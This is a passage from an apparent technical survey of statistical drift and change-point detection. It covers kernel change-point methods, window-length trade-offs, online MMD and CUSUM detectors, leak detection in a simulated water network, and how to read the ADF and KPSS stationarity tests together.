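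Statisticians had used this recursion for changes in the mean since the 1950s. Harchaoui and Cappé (2007), in *Retrospective Mutiple Change-Point Estimation with Kernels*, replaced the squared deviations with the kernel cost. They tested it on 200 points in the plane, in eight segments drawn alternately from two interlocking half-rings. The kernel version located the boundaries fairly accurately, while the squared-deviation version failed. They also segmented brain recordings of three people who switched between mental tasks, and assigned 79%, 74% and 61% of the points correctly. A supervised classifier trained on labelled sessions scored 76%, 69% and 60%.

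In all these experiments, Harchaoui and Cappé set the number of segments in advance. When they set it too low, the algorithm tended to miss very short segments, as the weights above would suggest.

### Choosing the number of segments

An operator looking for drift does not know the number of changes. Arlot, Celisse and Harchaoui (2012), in *A Kernel Multiple Change-point Algorithm via Model Selection*, run the dynamic programme for every D up to a maximum and then choose the D that minimises

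I_D(n) + c₁ log B(n, D) + c₂ D

where B(n, D) is the number of ways to divide n points into D segments. The logarithmic term is needed because the best of 10²³ segmentations will fit the noise better than the best of 999, even if nothing has changed.

To set c₁ and c₂, they use regression to estimate how fast the cost falls at values of D well above any plausible number of changes. Extra segments there mostly fit noise, so this rate shows how much a useless segment lowers the cost. They set the penalty at twice that rate. They advise against a penalty simply proportional to D, like b above, which often found too many changes when they tried it.

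Their hardest test on one-dimensional data used series of 1,000 independent points in 11 segments. The distribution alternated among a coin flip, a normal and an exponential, all with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. Given the true number of segments, the linear kernel placed its boundaries more or less at random. The Gaussian kernel found each boundary exactly in 38% to 47% of the series, and placed a boundary in the right block of six points in 70% to 79% of them.

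### Scaling the difference by the variation within segments

KCP measures all distances in the feature space on the same scale, although the data may vary far more in some directions than in others, and the variation may differ between segments. Arlot and colleagues warn that, with the linear kernel, a changing noise level can make the best segmentation wrong for every D, so that no penalty can correct the result.

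Harchaoui, Bach and Moulines (2008), in *Kernel Change-point Analysis*, scale the difference by the variation within segments. For a possible boundary after point r, let μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ be the average feature vectors before and after it, and let Σ̂₁ and Σ̂₂ be the corresponding covariances. The *kernel Fisher discriminant ratio* is

KFDR(r) = r(n − r)/n · ‖(S + γI)^(−1/2) (μ̂₂ − μ̂₁)‖²

with S = (r/n) Σ̂₁ + ((n − r)/n) Σ̂₂. Without the factor containing S, this is exactly the saving that KCP makes by splitting the series at r. The factor divides the difference in each direction by the standard deviation within the segments in that direction. The small constant γ, which they set to 10⁻⁵, prevents division by numbers close to zero.

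Suppose a single variable has 100 points on each side of a boundary and its mean changes by 0.5. With a linear kernel, splitting the data at the boundary reduces the total squared deviation from the segment means by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, however noisy the variable is. Dividing this reduction by the variance within segments gives about 1,250 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.5 if it is 5.

Unlike basic KCP, this method tests the null hypothesis that the series contains no change. Harchaoui and colleagues standardise the ratio at each r and take the largest value, excluding boundaries too close to either end. Since the largest of many values is often high by chance, they derive the threshold from the distribution of the maximum. In their experiments, they estimated it with 10,000 bootstrap resamples.

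As the series gets longer, the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level and the power approaches 1. Both results assume independent observations and at most one change. To find several changes, the researchers slide a window along the series, short enough to contain only one change but typically longer than 50 points. On the brain recordings, the three accuracies they report match those of the 2007 method, so those data give no reason to prefer either method.

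### Eleven segments from a straight line

Both methods assume the distribution is constant between changes. A trend violates this assumption, and KCP's behavior under one is easy to calculate with the linear kernel.

Let the signal rise by a at every step. A segment of L points has a sum of squared deviations of about a²L³/12. Dividing n points into m equal segments gives L = n/m, so the total cost with the penalty is about

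m · a²(n/m)³/12 + bm = a²n³/(12m²) + bm

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = (a²n³/(6b))^(1/3)

Let the noise have variance 1, and let a = 0.01 and n = 1,000. A common penalty is b = 2 ln n ≈ 13.8, which adds ln n for each segment's mean and ln n for its location. The formula gives m ≈ 10.6, and the best whole number is 11. Noise barely changes this, because with fixed boundaries an extra segment reduces the cost due to noise by only about 1. KCP would therefore report about ten change points, although the signal never changes suddenly. It rises by about 0.9 within each segment, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise.

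More data will not help. In the formula, m is proportional to n for fixed a and b, so KCP reports a change about every 94 steps for as long as the trend lasts. A slope one fifth as steep would still give about four segments in 1,000 points.

A larger penalty can suppress these splits, but it would also make KCP miss large jumps. Cutting the ramp in half saves 250 × 5² = 6,250, because the means of the two halves differ by 5, so the penalty would have to exceed 6,250 to keep the ramp in one piece. In an otherwise flat series of the same length, splitting at a jump of size δ in the middle saves 250δ², so KCP with that penalty would miss every jump of up to five standard deviations. A Gaussian kernel does not solve the problem either, because a steadily moving mean also moves the mean embedding.

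Seasonal data can have a similar effect. Arlot and colleagues applied KCP with a Gaussian kernel to 63,651 hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic, recorded from January 2005 to September 2012. Waves there are high in winter and low in summer, and KCP divided the record into 16 segments. The researchers considered this realistic because they wanted to separate the seasons, for example to plan offshore wind farms. An operator who treated each boundary as a drift alarm would get 15 alarms in under eight years, many of them for the normal change of season.

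### Guarantees for independent data

KCP has two kinds of guarantee, and they apply differently to the ramp. Arlot and colleagues proved an *oracle inequality*, which bounds the error when the segmentation is used to approximate the series. It assumes independent observations, a bound on k(x, x) over the data and a large enough penalty. With high probability, the squared error of the estimated mean embeddings is then at most twice the smallest sum of error and penalty that any segmentation achieves, plus a small remainder.

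This result holds even if the series has no true change points. Eleven flat steps can approximate a ramp well, but it would be misleading to read them as eleven regimes.

Garreau and Arlot (2016) proved in *Consistent change-point detection with kernels* that KCP finds the true change points, again assuming independent data and bounded k(x, x). For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, k(x, x) is always bounded, but for the linear kernel it is bounded only if the data are. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026), which uses the same form of penalty, truncates its simulated data for this reason when the kernel is linear.

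KCP finds the correct number of changes with high probability if the penalty lies within a certain range. The penalty has to be large enough to prevent splits caused by noise, and small enough that splitting at the smallest real change in the shortest segment still improves the fit by more than the penalty. The error in the estimated locations then grows no faster than log n time steps, where n is the series length, so it shrinks as a fraction of the series at a rate of log(n)/n.

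The constants in the theorem are very conservative. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and a series of normal values whose mean shifts by half a standard deviation halfway through, no penalty lies between the theorem's lower and upper limits at 95% confidence until the series has about 660,000 points. Garreau and Arlot recommend choosing the penalty from the data instead of using these limits. They also analyse a penalty proportional to the number of segments, which is simpler to handle mathematically but which Arlot and colleagues advise against.

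The theorem does not cover trends. Garreau and Arlot define a true boundary as any place where two neighbouring points have different mean embeddings. On a ramp with a characteristic kernel, this happens at every step, so the true segmentation of 1,000 points has 1,000 segments and no penalty lies in the required range. They mention detecting gradual changes as a separate problem, which they do not address.

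### Observations that depend on their recent past

Neighbouring values of a logged metric are rarely independent. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2025), in *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation*, extended the theory to series in which observations more than m steps apart are independent. (This m is a number of time steps, not of segments.) For a series of length T, they assume that:

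- the series is strictly stationary between changes;
- the kernel is bounded and characteristic;
- neighbouring segments differ by at least a fixed MMD;
- the shortest segment grows faster than √(T log T) but more slowly than T;
- the penalty grows in proportion to √(T log T), with a constant above a stated minimum.

Under these conditions, the probability that KCP finds the correct number of changes approaches 1. With a further condition on stretches that contain several changes, its errors in locating them become negligible compared with the length of the shortest segment.

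The required penalty is far too large for the series Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia studied. With T = 1,000, m = 20 and a Gaussian kernel, the penalty is about 24,400 per change. The cost of the whole series cannot exceed 1,000, so KCP would never report a change. In their simulation, the constant that worked best gives a penalty of about 8.3 at this length, almost 3,000 times smaller. They acknowledge that their value is below the theoretical minimum and say this is common in practice. The experiments therefore test the method with a penalty the theorem does not cover.

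For the simulation, the language model GPT-4.1 generated 500 sentences on each of five topics, such as coffee and dogs, using only the previous 10, 20 or 30 sentences as context for each new one. The researchers joined passages on different topics into sequences of up to 2,000 sentences, converted each sentence to a numerical vector and ran KCP on the vectors. Segmentation errors fell as the sequences grew longer.

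This procedure does not strictly produce m-dependent text, because each sentence can carry information from earlier sentences outside the model's context. Many logged metrics are not m-dependent either. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, it depends directly on only one earlier value, but values h steps apart have correlation 0.9^h, which never reaches zero. *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings* (2026) describes the m-dependence assumption as a tractable stand-in for short-range dependence, not a literal model of language.

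Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also tested KCP on existing text collections. Their main measure, P_k, is the probability of wrongly judging whether two sentences a fixed distance apart belong to the same segment. Guessing scores roughly 50%.

| Text | KCP, range over kernels and sentence encoders | Unsupervised comparison methods | Supervised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 documents made by joining research abstracts | 13% to 24% | 29% to 48% | Not reported |
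| Wiki-300, 300 Wikipedia documents | 45% to 51% | 50% to 60% | 34% |
| Wiki-50, a smaller Wikipedia set | 45% to 51% | 47% to 64% | 17% to 18% |

KCP did much better on the joined abstracts than on the Wikipedia documents. This may be because joined abstracts have abrupt boundaries by construction, whereas an article's subject can shift gradually within a section. The penalty constant was also chosen using another collection of artificially assembled documents, which may have put KCP at a disadvantage on ordinary articles.

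### Why the theory needs constant segments

Other results allow dependence that fades without ever reaching zero. *Change point detection and inference in multivariate non-parametric models under mixing conditions* (Madrid Padilla, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers a related method based on estimated densities. *Multiple change-points detection based on U-Statistics under weak dependence* (Ngatchou-Wandji, Elharfaoui and Harel, 2025) covers tests for a given number of changes, under a condition that common autoregressive models satisfy. Both papers still assume that each observation's distribution stays the same between changes.

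KCP needs this assumption to rule out false changes. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia prove that splitting a segment with a constant distribution saves less than the penalty, because the two halves differ only by noise. Weaker dependence reduces this noise, but it does not remove a real difference between the halves. On a ramp, halving a segment of length L saves about a²L³/16. In the earlier example, this exceeds the penalty of 13.8 once the segment is longer than 130 steps, even if the observations are independent.

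Fitting a sloping line to each segment instead of a constant would avoid these splits. But KCP would then also miss a steady rise in refused payments when that rise was the problem the operator wanted to catch.

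## Window length, slow trends and repeating cycles

KCP needs the whole series before it starts, so an operator who wants alarms while data are still arriving usually repeats a two-sample test such as MMD every hour or day, comparing recent data with older data. The changes the test can detect depend on how much recent data it uses and which older data it compares them with.

### Fixed, growing and sliding references

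The current window normally slides: it holds the latest n observations, and each new one pushes out the oldest. In their survey of drift detection, Hinder and colleagues describe three kinds of reference window:

- A *fixed* reference keeps the same stretch of data, such as the month after launch, until someone resets it.
- A *growing* reference starts at a fixed time and absorbs observations as they leave the current window.
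- A *sliding* reference has a constant length and moves along the stream, often directly behind the current window.

### Delay against power

Suppose the mean of a metric jumps by δ standard deviations, and the reference is so long that its own noise is negligible. After k further observations, with k at most n, a share k/n of the current window comes from after the jump. The two window means then differ by δk/n on average, with a standard error of 1/√n. The difference in standard errors is

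δk/√n

If an alarm requires the window's mean to differ from the reference mean by three standard errors, a shift of δ standard deviations triggers it after about k = 3√n/δ observations, where n is the window length. Since k cannot exceed n, the window must hold at least 9/δ² observations for the difference to reach the threshold.

| Window length | Delay for a jump of 0.5 | Delay for a jump of 0.1 |
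|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | Threshold not reached on average |
| 100 | 60 | Threshold not reached on average |
| 900 | 180 | 900 |
| 2,500 | 300 | 1,500 |

A window of 36 is best for the larger jump but nearly useless for the smaller one. A window of 900 can detect both, but takes five times as long as necessary to detect the larger one. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, note that the best window length for kernel methods likewise depends on the distance between the old and new distributions, which the operator does not know in advance.

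Choosing a window length is harder for a single dependent series. Dependence limits the information in a short window, and a longer window mixes data from before and after the drift. Hinder and colleagues call this problem the "uncertainty principle of drift learning."

### A trend of 0.001 per observation

If the mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per observation, the expected means of two adjacent 100-observation windows differ by 0.1 standard deviations, because the windows' centres are 100 observations apart. With independent noise, the standard error of that difference is √(2/100) = 0.14. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level would therefore reject about 11% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no trend.

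Waiting does not help, because adjacent windows always differ by 0.1. After 10,000 observations the mean has risen by ten standard deviations, and each comparison still looks like noise. An older reference makes the trend obvious much sooner. After 1,100 observations, the three kinds of reference give these results:

| Reference | Difference in means | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
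|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, the previous 100 observations | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.7 |
| Growing, the first 1,000 observations | 0.55 | 0.105 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, the first 100 observations | 1.00 | 0.141 | 7.1 |

MMD also detects large shifts more easily than small ones. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and 100 points per window, a shift of 0.1 can't be distinguished from noise, but a shift of 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.18, about 20 times the average estimate when nothing has changed.

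A sliding reference can also catch this trend if the windows are longer or further apart. Adjacent windows of 262 observations differ by three standard errors, as do windows of 100 with a gap of about 324 between them. But the operator would need to know roughly how steep the trend is to choose these numbers.

### Alarms that continue after a harmless change

A test against a fixed reference can keep flagging an old change even if the change is harmless. After the clothing brand changed its style, for example, every later comparison with the old catalogue could raise an alarm until someone reset the reference.

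With two adjacent sliding windows, the alarm for a sudden change stops on its own. MMD rises as the current window fills with new data, peaks when the boundary between the windows coincides with the change, and falls as the reference window fills with new data too. With windows of 100 observations each, the full rise and fall takes 200 observations.

The Shape Drift Detector, covered in the survey by Hinder and colleagues, searches for this rise and fall and runs the MMD test only at the peak. In their experiments on streams of 750 observations, it detected weaker sudden drifts than an MMD test that always split its data in the middle. However, the method assumes that changes are abrupt and far enough apart. On the steady trend above, the expected MMD between adjacent windows is constant, so it has no peak.

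Another option is to reset the reference after each alarm. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) does this by retraining its autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the data, on recent data. This prevents a harmless change from causing endless alarms. But if nobody acts on an alarm about a real leak, the leaking network becomes the new reference.

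### Weekdays and weekends

Suppose an hourly metric has mean 0 on weekdays and −1 at weekends, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A one-day window holds 24 values, so the changes of 1 in the mean from Friday to Saturday and from Sunday to Monday are each 3.5 standard errors. A monitor comparing each day with the previous one would raise about two alarms a week, or 104 a year, although the weekly pattern never changes.

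One-week windows remove these alarms. Any seven consecutive days include five weekdays and two weekend days, so adjacent windows have the same expected mean whichever day they start on. Six-day windows work less well because they contain either one or two weekend days. Depending on the starting day, the expected mean either stays the same from one window to the next or rises or falls by 1/6.

One-week windows discard the order of events within the week. If the two quiet days move from the weekend to Tuesday and Wednesday, full weeks before and after the move contain the same mix of values, so MMD cannot distinguish them. Treating each week as a single data point would preserve the order but leave only 52 points a year.

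A week-long window also makes brief disturbances harder to detect. One abnormal day makes up a seventh of the window, so the squared MMD is 1/49 of what it would be if the whole week were abnormal. Hinder and colleagues describe a stream that switches from distribution A to B and back to A. If the boundary between the windows falls in the middle of B, both windows contain the same mixture, and comparing them shows no change.

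### Leaks in a water network

Water use has daily, weekly and seasonal cycles, and a small leak changes the pressure only slightly. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, studied leak detection under these conditions on L-Town, a simulated network modelled on parts of the old town of Limassol, Cyprus. They used an area with 661 nodes and 29 pressure sensors. Each simulation covered 364 days, with a reading every 15 minutes and one leak that began partway through and lasted to the end. The leaks ranged from 7 to 19 millimetres in diameter.

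For one of the leaks, they computed MMD between adjacent windows of different lengths and looked for the characteristic rise and fall:

- One-day windows indicated drift at weekends.
- Windows slightly shorter than a week produced strong oscillations.
- With windows of two weeks or more, seasonal drift outweighed the leak.

The study used one-week windows, which hold 672 readings per sensor. Subtracting an average week before testing also removes the weekly cycle, but it requires leak-free historical data, and in preliminary experiments it worked less well than choosing the right window length.

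When the boundary between the windows fell at the start of the leak, the two-window methods detected leaks much better than methods that tracked increases in prediction error. Models that forecast the next pressure reading detected small leaks little better than chance, because they predicted pressure in the leaking network almost as accurately as in the intact one. The best two-window method was D3, which trains a classifier to distinguish the two windows and treats success as a sign of drift. It reliably detected even 7-millimetre leaks, on which MMD and feature-wise KS tests scored lower.

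In practice the operator does not know when a leak starts, so the researchers also moved the boundary. With the boundary four days before the leak, only three of the seven days in the current window contained leak data. Most methods still gave reasonable scores for all but the smallest leaks. A linear version of D3 detected the smallest ones after five days.

The DAWIDD method gained little from the one-week windows. It tests whether readings within a single block depend on time, so unlike MMD it is sensitive to their order and can flag a regular cycle as drift.

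These results come from a single simulated network, and the researchers chose the window length by studying that network. A real utility would have to find its own cycles, and public holidays would break the exact seven-day match.

### Accumulating small differences

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) methods have no current window of fixed length. They keep a running total that small differences can push up over time. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, combine this idea with MMD. For each new pair of observations x₁, x₂, their method (KCUSUM) draws a pair y₁, y₂ from a reference sample and computes

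v = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁) − δ

Here δ is a small allowance, unrelated to the jump size above. The method adds v to the running total Z, resets Z to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when Z exceeds a threshold h. The average of v is the MMD² between the new data and the reference, minus δ. Z therefore tends to fall before a change and to rise afterwards if MMD² exceeds δ.

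In one example, the variance of a normal series rises from 1 to 4 at observation 200. With δ = 1/40 and h = 5, KCUSUM raised an alarm at observation 225. Ordinary CUSUM, which requires exact knowledge of both distributions, raised one at observation 212 with a threshold of 10.

This single run makes KCUSUM look faster than it usually is. With the Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, MMD² between the two distributions is 0.094, so Z gains only about 0.07 per pair. Without noise, it would take 144 observations to climb from 0 to 5. These settings would also cause frequent false alarms, about one per 300 observations by a standard approximation. Before the change, Z tends to fall by only 0.025 per pair, while v has a standard deviation of 0.54. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

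The allowance also determines which trends KCUSUM can detect. With δ = 1/40 and the same kernel, the mean of standard normal data has to shift by more than 0.36 before Z tends to rise, and the ramp of 0.001 per observation reaches that point after about 360 observations. KCUSUM can therefore detect slow trends, but like any method with a fixed reference, it keeps raising alarms after a harmless change larger than the allowance.

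KCUSUM also needs a reliable reference sample from before the change. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (Saravanan, Siehien and colleagues, 2024) applies it to scientific simulations, where researchers can have such samples, for example the movements of a protein's atoms in a vacuum. An operator monitoring customers may have no period known to be free of drift.

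### Testing many window lengths

Another approach is to test several window lengths at once. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015) uses a single length, comparing the latest block of observations with several reference blocks of the same size. *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection* (Wei and Xie, 2022) takes the maximum of such statistics over several window lengths, which makes it more sensitive to small changes. This method differs from KCUSUM, despite the similar name. It still needs reference data and a maximum window length.

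Testing every possible boundary would remove the need for a maximum window length, but the computation would grow with the length of the stream. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that reduces the computation by storing the data in buckets whose sizes are powers of two. When two buckets have the same size, the method merges them, so after 13 observations there are buckets of 8, 4 and 1. It keeps only a sample of the observations in each bucket, along with sums of kernel values from which it can compute MMD at each boundary between buckets. After t observations, memory grows in proportion to log t and the time per new observation to log² t. In experiments, the method had the highest F1 score (a measure that combines missed changes and false alarms) on all six data sets, and on four when only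 detections with short delays counted as successes.

Online RFF-MMD, which Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun introduced in 2025, stores even less. Each bucket holds only a count and a sum of random Fourier feature vectors, which is enough to approximate MMD. The method compares the latest 1, 2, 4, 8, … observations with everything before them, so the candidate change times form a *dyadic grid*, with distances from the present that are powers of two. With a million observations, it needs at most 19 comparisons, while testing every possible boundary would take 999,999. The buckets usually only approximate this grid, because their boundaries depend on how many observations have arrived.

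Limiting the grid to window lengths that are powers of two loses little, because one of them always covers at least half the observations since a change and none from before it. If the change happened 100 observations ago, the latest 64 observations all come from the new distribution. The other 36 end up in the reference, where they make little difference if the history is long.

Memory use and the time per observation both grow in proportion to log n, where n is the number of observations so far. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun also prove that, with high probability, the detection delay is at most a constant times log(2η/α)/MMD², where η is the number of observations before the change and α is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm. Halving the MMD roughly quadruples this bound. They show that no method can improve on the bound by more than logarithmic factors in the worst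 case. The guarantee assumes independent observations, a single abrupt change and enough data before it.

### The 2025 experiments

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun compared Online RFF-MMD with the scan B-statistic, Wei and Xie's kernel CUSUM and NEWMA. NEWMA compares two running averages that discount old data at different rates, and these rates work much like two window lengths.

The synthetic streams began with 64 observations from a 20-dimensional standard normal distribution, then switched to a mixed normal, Laplace or uniform distribution. Online RFF-MMD used 1,000 random features. The scan B-statistic and NEWMA used a window parameter of 50, and kernel CUSUM used windows of up to 50. The scan B-statistic and kernel CUSUM also received 1,000 reference observations from before the change, and NEWMA processed 400 extra ones. Online RFF-MMD had the shortest average delay over 100 repetitions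 for all three changes. It was also the fastest in a second experiment, where a stream of MNIST images switched from the digit 0 to another digit.

Online RFF-MMD had one advantage in the comparison, because it could use longer stretches of data when a change was hard to detect. The other methods were limited to windows of at most 50, following Wei and Xie's earlier experiment, so the results don't show how well they would do with windows suited to each change.

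The experiments also used far more data from before the change than the 64 observations. To set the thresholds, the researchers ran 100 simulations of the unchanged stream, each ten times as long as the target run length (the average number of observations between false alarms). For a target of 10,000, this takes ten million observations, which an operator with one stream and no model of it cannot simulate.

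The paper also derives a threshold that needs no such data:

λ = √2 + √(2 ln(4γ log₂(2γ)))

where γ is the target run length. The method multiplies each MMD value by √(m(n − m)/n), with m recent observations out of n, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds λ. For γ = 10,000, λ is about 6.6. With the one-dimensional Gaussian kernel used above and a long history, a mean shift of half a standard deviation would take about 900 observations to reach it. The researchers tested this threshold on MNIST streams with 512 images before the change and 1,024 after it. Delays were longer, but the method detected every change reliably except the one from 0 to 5 when γ was 100,000.

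### Cycles and trends on the dyadic grid

Testing many window lengths does not prevent false alarms from cycles. In the weekday example, late on a Sunday, the latest 32 hours all fall on the weekend. Their mean is −1, while the long-run mean is −2/7, a difference of about four standard errors. The grid's block lengths are powers of two, including 128 and 256 hours, so none equals the 168 hours in a week. Even if one did, a shorter block could still trigger an alarm, because one large difference is enough.

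Slow trends are easier to detect because the reference includes old data. With a threshold of 6.6 and the same kernel, Online RFF-MMD would detect the ramp of 0.001 per observation after roughly 1,600 observations. It would then discard the data before the estimated change, restart, and report another change about every 1,000 observations. As with KCP on a ramp, the alarm dates would not correspond to any real event.

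Newer methods also require a window length. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) fixes the window at ten observations in its online experiments. The method detects strong changes quickly, but ten observations would rarely be enough to detect the small jumps in the table above.

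## Unit roots and stationarity in the ADF and KPSS tests

MMD and the kernel change-point methods compare stretches of data. The ADF and KPSS tests each fit a simple model to one entire observed series, such as the daily share of refused payments, without a reference window. ADF tests whether shocks to the series have permanent effects, and KPSS tests whether the series fluctuates around a constant level or a straight trend line.

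### A random walk and noise around a line

Two quite different models can produce a series that climbs:

- **Noise around a line** (trend-stationary): X_t = a + bt + ε_t
- **Random walk with a slope** (unit root): X_t = X_{t−1} + b + ε_t

Econometricians call b in the random walk its "drift", which is a different use of the word from the one here.

Suppose a fault raises the share of refused payments by one percentage point on a single day. In the trend-stationary model, the next day's value is back near the line, but in the random walk every later value is one point higher than it would have been. The standard deviation around the line stays at σ in the trend-stationary model, while in the random walk it reaches 20σ after 400 days.

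Many real series are stationary but return to their mean slowly. For example, if each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, a shock loses half its size in about seven steps. In a short record, such a series is hard to distinguish from a random walk.

### The ADF regression

The ADF test regresses each change in the series, Δy_t = y_t − y_{t−1}, on the previous level and on earlier changes:

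Δy_t = α + βt + φy_{t−1} + ψ₁Δy_{t−1} + … + ψ_pΔy_{t−p} + e_t

The coefficient φ measures the pull back towards the level or line. If φ is negative, the series tends to fall after a high value. If φ = 0, the current value has no influence on the next change, and the series has a unit root. The lagged differences absorb short-term dependence that would otherwise remain in the errors. Analysts usually choose the number of lags from the data, for example by starting with many and repeatedly dropping the longest until the longest one left is statistically significant.

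The test statistic is φ̂ divided by its standard error, as in an ordinary t-test, but the usual t tables do not apply. In a large sample, the 5% critical value for a one-sided t-test is −1.645. When the regression includes a constant, the statistic for a random walk falls below this value about 46% of the time. The correct 5% critical values are about −2.86 with a constant and −3.41 with a constant and a trend.

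The tables fail because the regressor y_{t−1} is itself a random walk when the null hypothesis is true. Its sum of squares does not settle down to a predictable value as the sample grows. Steland (2010), in *Weighted Dickey-Fuller Processes for Detecting Stationarity*, gives the limit for the simplest version, without a constant or trend. If ρ̂ is the estimated coefficient of y_{t−1} in a regression for y_t, then n(ρ̂ − 1) converges to

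½(B(1)² − 1) / ∫B(r)²dr

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. This distribution is not normal. Estimating a constant pushes the statistic further down, because any finite path lies partly above and partly below its own average and so appears to return to it.

The stricter limits give the test low power to detect slow mean reversion. For the series with coefficient 0.9, φ is −0.1 and its standard error is roughly √(0.19/n). With 100 observations, the statistic averages about −2.3, which is short of both limits. The average reaches −2.86 at about 155 observations and −3.41 at about 220.

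Simulations by Lopes (2006), in *Finite sample effects of pure seasonal mean shifts on Dickey-Fuller tests*, agree with this estimate. He applied the test with a trend and no lagged differences to quarterly series that were stationary around a line, again with a coefficient of 0.9. The test rejected the unit root in 7% of series with 48 observations, 16% with 96 and 43% with 160. An operator who treated every failure to reject as an alarm would get a false alarm on 57% of these series even with 40 years of data.

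### The KPSS statistic

KPSS starts from a model with three parts: a line, a random walk and stationary noise.

y_t = α + ξt + r_t + ε_t, with r_t = r_{t−1} + u_t

The null hypothesis is that u_t has zero variance, which turns the random walk into a constant. The level version also sets ξ = 0. To compute the statistic:

1. Regress the series on a constant, or on a constant and a trend, and keep the residuals e₁, …, eₙ.
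2. Form the partial sums S_t = e₁ + … + e_t.
3. Estimate the long-run variance s², which includes the covariances between residuals up to m steps apart:

   s² = (1/n) Σ e_t² + (2/n) Σ_{k=1}^{m} (1 − k/(m + 1)) Σ_t e_t e_{t−k}

4. Compute KPSS = Σ S_t² / (n²s²).

At the 5% level, the KPSS test rejects when its statistic exceeds 0.463 for the level version or 0.146 for the trend version. Simulations in Kagalwala's (2022) software paper, *kpsstest*, gave nearly the same critical values, 0.461 and 0.148.

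The partial sums stay small if the residuals fluctuate around zero, because positive and negative values soon cancel, but they build up if the series spends a long time on one side of its fitted level. With m = 0, the series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives a KPSS statistic of 0.06, while 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 0.69. (Eight points are too few for the limits to be accurate.) The two series contain the same values, so the statistics differ only because of the order, which MMD ignores within a window.

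The number of lags m matters because dependence also makes partial sums larger. For the series with coefficient 0.9, the long-run variance is 19 times the ordinary variance, so a statistic computed with m = 0 would be about 19 times too large. But if m is large, a real change in level also inflates s², making the change harder to detect. Kagalwala recommends a variant by Hobijn, Franses and Ooms that chooses the number of lags from the data and raises fewer false alarms on strongly dependent series.

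### Reading the two results together

Kwiatkowski and colleagues introduced KPSS in 1992 and, according to Kagalwala, recommended using it together with a unit-root test. The two tests have opposite null hypotheses, and together they have four possible outcomes. For each outcome, the table compares the conclusion the results support with a common rule of thumb from *Stationarity and detrending (ADF/KPSS)*, a tutorial for the widely used Python library statsmodels.

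| ADF | KPSS | What the results support | The common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | Stationary around the fitted level or line | Stationary |
| Does not reject | Rejects | A unit root, or a trend or break that the tests left out | Not stationary |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits | Difference-stationary, so take differences |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | The data do not settle the question | Trend-stationary, so remove the trend |

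The last two rows of the rule are wrong. When neither test rejects, the ADF result can't be evidence that the series is trend-stationary. In Lopes's simulations with 48 observations, ADF failed to reject for 93% of trend-stationary series, and it should fail to reject for 95% of random walks, so the result is almost equally likely in both cases. With 160 observations the figures are 57% and 95%, so a failure to reject favours the random walk. Any support for trend-stationarity would have to come from KPSS, which may have failed to reject only because the series was short.

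Calculating what a trend does to the two statistics also contradicts the rule. Take 480 observations of a line plus independent noise with standard deviation 1, and use the versions with only a constant:

- With a slope of 0.002 per step, the ADF statistic is about −20 without lagged differences, and the KPSS statistic is about 1.6 with 17 lags. Both tests reject, so the rule prescribes differencing.
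- With a slope of 0.05, the ADF statistic is about −2.2 and the KPSS statistic about 2.7. Only KPSS rejects, so the rule gives "not stationary".

Neither series falls in the row that the rule labels trend-stationary. If both regressions include a trend, ADF rejects and KPSS usually does not, which is the result in the first row. An analyst can therefore identify a trend-stationary series by including the trend, without needing both tests to fail to reject.

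Differencing is the wrong remedy for a series like this. It turns independent noise into ε_t − ε_{t−1}, which has twice the variance and a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring values. Removing the trend is a better response, as *Multi-site modelling and reconstruction of past extreme skew surges* illustrates. Only the KPSS test had cast doubt on the stationarity of the storm-surge series. After the researchers removed the trends, neither test gave strong evidence against stationarity, although one KPSS p-value was 0.06.

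The statsmodels tutorial misapplies its own rule for combining the two tests. It tests yearly sunspot counts from 1700 to 2008 and gets a p-value of 0.053 from ADF and 0.016 from KPSS. At the 0.05 level, ADF does not reject a unit root and KPSS rejects stationarity, so by that rule the series is not stationary. But the tutorial concludes that the series is trend-stationary, then differences it and calls this detrending. The series also has a cycle of about 11 years, which neither test models.

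Agreement between ADF and KPSS does not fully establish stationarity. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (2023) applies both tests to features extracted from surveillance video. ADF rejected a unit root for every feature, but the survey notes that this does not imply stationarity and adds KPSS as a further check. After the researchers transformed the series, both tests indicated stationarity. The survey's definition of stationarity also requires constant variance, which neither test is designed to check.

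### Breaks in level and slope

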